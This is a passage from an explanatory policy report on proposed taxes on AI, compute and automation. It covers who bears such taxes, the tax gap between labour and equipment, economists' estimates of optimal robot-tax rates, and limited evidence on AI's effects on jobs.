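| 3% | 5 days | 16 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 50 days |
| 100% | 110 days | 1 year |

The table assumes that providers pass on the whole tax and that AI can already do the work. A five-day delay would not help someone who needs to retrain. If AI prices stopped falling, the tax would protect the same tasks for as long as it stayed in force, but automation would also be less of a threat to workers.

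### Which taxes reach the employer

A tax affects the employer's choice only if it raises the price the employer pays. The next table shows how much each tax would add to a $10,000 AI bill if every seller passed it on in full. It assumes that half the bill pays for computing and that servers make up four-fifths of the cost of computing.

| Tax | Added to the employer's bill |
|---|---|
| 3% of AI revenue | $300 |
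| 50 cents per million tokens, on a model that costs $15 per million | $333 |
| 50 cents per million tokens, on a model that costs 30 cents per million | $16,667 |
| 3% of data center receipts | $150 |
| Loss of bonus depreciation on servers | About $130 |
| Virginia's electricity tax | About $28 |
| Tax on final consumers only | $0 |
| Tax on windfall profits | $0 |

Mark Cuban's flat charge would have by far the largest effect, but only on cheap models. Even with the charge, the AI would cost $26,667, a quarter of what the worker costs.

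How much of a tax sellers pass on depends partly on how full the data centers are. When they are full, the price of computing is whatever customers will pay for a limited supply. A tax on receipts doesn't change what customers will pay, and an operator won't switch off a server that still earns more than it costs to run, so the owners bear most of the tax at first. The price rises later, as operators build fewer data centers than they would have without the tax. Taxes on equipment raise the price only in this slower way, because they add nothing to the cost of running a server already in place.

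In the long run, competing providers with thin margins would have to pass most of a tax on tokens or AI revenue on to customers. A provider with few rivals might absorb part of it.

The last two taxes in the table don't affect an employer's decision whether to automate, as their supporters intend. Korinek and Lockwood, in their shorter article for Brookings, want companies to keep their incentive to automate.

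### The gap between taxes on labor and equipment

Simon Johnson sees the tax as a way to slow automation, though in the fuller quotation Michel gives, he called it only a lever "to consider". Albrecht agrees that the tax would slow automation and disputes only whether that would be good.

One reason slowing automation might be desirable is that the US tax code already encourages it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that labor income was taxed at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on income from equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation rules account for about half of that decline.

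The gap can make automation wasteful. In the close case above, the employer saves $165 by automating the task. Suppose taxes take 30% of the $10,765 and the worker would have accepted the remaining $7,500 or so. The employer then spends $10,600 on AI to replace work that someone would have done for about $7,500 after tax. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", because it displaces people without making production much cheaper. The waste disappears if the worker soon finds another job that is just as productive.

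The 2025 tax law widened the gap by making the immediate deduction for equipment permanent. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the tax rate on a corporation's new equipment fell from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on packaged software from 20.2% to 1.8%. When a corporation borrows the full price of the equipment, the rate is minus 21.2%, so the tax code subsidizes the purchase.

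The gap matters less to the employer than it appears from these rates. The tax on labor applies to everything a worker earns, but the tax on equipment applies only to the return left after subtracting the equipment's loss in value. Suppose a server loses a fifth of its value each year and its owner needs an 8% return after tax. At a tax rate of 3.3%, the server has to bring in 28.3% of its price each year. At 26.65%, the rate Acemoglu and colleagues consider best for capital, it has to bring in 30.9%. The higher rate raises the server's yearly cost by about 9% and the employer's $10,000 AI bill by about $370. Taxing servers at that rate would therefore do about as little to protect the $100,000 job as a 4% tax on AI would.

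#### Fixing the imbalance directly

PYMNTS reported that Erik Brynjolfsson would rather correct this imbalance between taxes on labor and capital than tax computing. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that this would be the best policy. They would tax labor at 18.22% and capital at 26.65%, which they estimate would raise employment by 4.02% and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. With those rates in place, Congress would have no reason to tax automation as well, in line with Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of an earlier draft, Acemoglu says one advantage of this approach is that it leaves "automation decisions in the private sector".

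Cutting payroll taxes would be expensive. They raise $1.8 trillion a year at a combined rate of 15.3% for most workers, so cutting the rate by one percentage point would cost roughly $120 billion a year. That is about 40 times what a 3% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would raise.

If Congress can't change the taxes on labor and capital, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an automation tax of 10.15%. Employers would then automate a task only if that cut its cost by more than 10.15%. They estimate that employment would rise by 1.14%, or about 1.9 million jobs at the present level of employment.

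A higher automation tax, of 12.9%, combined with a small cut in the tax on capital would do even better. Improving machines at work they already do can raise the demand for labor elsewhere, while the harm comes from using machines for tasks that people do almost as cheaply. This is an argument against withdrawing bonus depreciation to slow automation, because that would make all equipment more expensive.

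Michel denies there is much of a gap. He puts the average federal tax rate on labor at 17%, and cites estimates for investment mostly between the mid-20s and the mid-30s. But a company's decision to buy one more server depends on the tax on that server, which the Congressional Research Service's figures measure more closely than an average does.

His point about payroll taxes is stronger. Economists generally think that workers bear these taxes through lower pay, even though employers send in half the money. If so, abolishing the employer's share would eventually raise the $100,000 salary toward $107,650, and the employer would have no more reason than before to keep the worker. But the adjustment could take years, and it can't happen where the minimum wage already holds pay above what the employer would otherwise offer. In both cases, the payroll tax makes a machine more attractive.

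### AI that replaces nobody

Pascual Restrepo helped design the 10.15% automation tax, which would apply to machines only when they take over work in which people have a comparative advantage. He objects to a compute tax because it would also apply to uses that replace nobody, such as drug discovery. ITIF makes the same objection and adds that small companies would have the most trouble affording the higher cost.

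A 3% tax would hardly stop a drug company from using AI that saves it years of laboratory work, for the same reason that it wouldn't save the $100,000 job. It would stop uses that are barely worthwhile. For example, a farm that pays $10,000 for AI forecasts worth $10,200 would give them up once the tax raised the price to $10,300, and nobody would gain a job. Whether the tax did more good than harm would depend on how many of the uses it stopped were of this kind, and no one has counted them.

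A tax on layoffs would spare the farm, but the government would need to know why each worker left. The same problem weakens Representative Casar's rule for open-weight models. ITIF thinks the effort is unnecessary because at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation, and higher productivity will create new ones. It may be right about the new jobs, but 8% of American jobs is about 13 million, which is a lot of people to move into other work.

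### The case for a small or temporary tax

Before the compute tax became a mainstream idea, economists had calculated how heavily a government should tax robots if it wanted to reduce inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. People in this economy choose their type of work when they are young and can't change it later. The government can see what people earn but not what they are capable of earning. If it gives low earners generous help, some highly paid people may work less to qualify. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to everyone else's, which lets the government help them more without creating this problem.

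The tax makes sense only while people who chose routine work in the past are still in the labor force. It would give young people a reason to enter an occupation with a poor future. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Rebelo and colleagues calculate a best rate of 5.1% for the decade from 2018, 2.2% for the next decade and 0.6% for the one after that. Then the tax should end. A government might find it hard to keep a promise to end it, because extending the tax would always help some routine workers.

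Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, need fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They assume competitive markets and an income tax that can't distinguish between occupations. The right tax on robots depends mainly on how much robots change wages at each level of income, which economists can estimate from data. One study they use found that an extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4% and the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points.

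An April 2022 draft puts the best robot tax at 3.78% to 6.42%. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) gives the published version's range as 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. The tax may need to fall as robots spread, even if inequality is still rising, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. Werning told Dizikes that supporters of a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

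Lawmakers are now proposing rates close to these results. Ending bonus depreciation would cost a profitable company about as much as a 3.3% tax on servers. If AI affects wages as robots did, a tax of that size could be justified as a modest way to reduce inequality, even though it would prevent very little automation.

But AI may affect different people. It now competes with office workers, many of whom Rebelo and colleagues count among those who gain from automation. In their March paper, Growiec and colleagues conclude that the government should *subsidize* AI until office workers start to consider manual jobs, because until then AI narrows the gap between office and manual workers. Giving everyone a basic income would not change this result. They don't calculate a rate.

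The September survey by Growiec and colleagues also gives no rate, and it deals with inequality rather than employment. It assumes that production needs both hardware and thinking, that either people or AI can do the thinking, and that the government shares the tax revenue equally among the population. In the short run, a token tax might reduce inequality more than a tax on hardware, because fewer people own AI companies than own other capital. In the long run, the hardware tax would work better, because the token tax would lose its base.

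The survey also discusses a proposal to sell a limited number of permits to build computing capacity and robots. Permits would slow automation more reliably than a tax, because the government would set the amount of computing directly instead of guessing how strongly companies would respond to a tax. But a tight limit could make AI very expensive, including for drug companies and farms.

### The case for a much higher tax

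*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for a tax that could be far larger, because companies that automate ignore the sales their competitors lose when laid-off workers spend less. As a result, they all automate more than is good for their combined profits.

Their illustrative figures imply a very high rate. Suppose AI costs $3,000 and replaces $10,000 of a worker's pay. The worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $3,500 in sales. If the industry has ten equal companies, the one that automates bears only $350 of that loss. The right tax is the other $3,150, or 105% of the AI's cost. The tax would fall if displaced workers found new jobs more easily, and the government could use the revenue to retrain them.

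The result depends heavily on where the money goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their higher profits in the industry. Companies also produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices, so some of what they lose goes to their customers as savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem remains when owners spend some of their gains in the industry, but the tax would then be smaller. Their argument is a better reason to study spending after layoffs than to adopt a 105% tax now.

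All these proposals depend on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable, which even the heads of AI companies disagree about. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) concludes that any fixed policy is risky, because a tax that suits one possibility causes large losses in the other. It proposes taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. Under this plan, Congress would first equalize the taxes on labor and capital, then create a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the rate according to real wages or the unemployment that AI causes.

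Casar's rates also rise with unemployment, but they never fall below 2% and 3%, so he would tax AI even if it were raising everyone's pay. Choi and Connell's proposed rule avoids that mistake, but it could tax AI for harm that AI didn't cause, because real wages also fall when fuel prices jump, and nobody has a reliable way to tell which unemployment AI has caused.

### Evidence on prices and jobs

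Nobody appears to have measured how much employers cut their AI purchases when the price rises. The nearest estimates concern equipment in general. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the 2025 law's deductions reduced the cost of using business capital by 2.3%, and it expects this to raise investment by 1.4%. If AI use responded in the same proportion, a 3% tax would reduce it by about 1.8%.

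There also appears to be no study of how a compute tax affects employment. Virginia's tax is too new, and adds too little to the price of AI, to have a visible effect on jobs. Chicago's cloud tax would be a better test, because its rate has risen to 15% and researchers could compare employers in the city with similar ones in the suburbs.

Studies of older tax changes reach different conclusions. South Korea reduced its tax incentives for investing in robots, a change often called the first robot tax. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting that this could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. In the United States, a study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues compared counties that benefited a lot from bonus depreciation with counties that benefited less. Investment was 3.3% higher and employment 2% higher in the counties that benefited more, with no difference in wages. The tax break on equipment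 seems to have added jobs, though some of them may have come from other counties, and the equipment was not today's AI.

Some people have already lost their jobs to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 workers in 2025 and cited AI as a main reason in over half the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their roles unnecessary. Such statements are weak evidence that AI caused the layoffs, because a company that has hired too many people would rather blame AI than admit its mistake.

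Goldman Sachs estimated in April that AI is reducing payroll growth across the US economy by 16,000 jobs a month, according to Moneywise. That is 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.1% of the labor force. If a 3% tax reduced AI use by 1.8%, and these losses fell in proportion, the tax would save about 3,500 jobs in its first year. The $3 billion it raised could pay for 37,500 public jobs, so at first, spending the revenue could support about ten times as many jobs as making AI more expensive would save.
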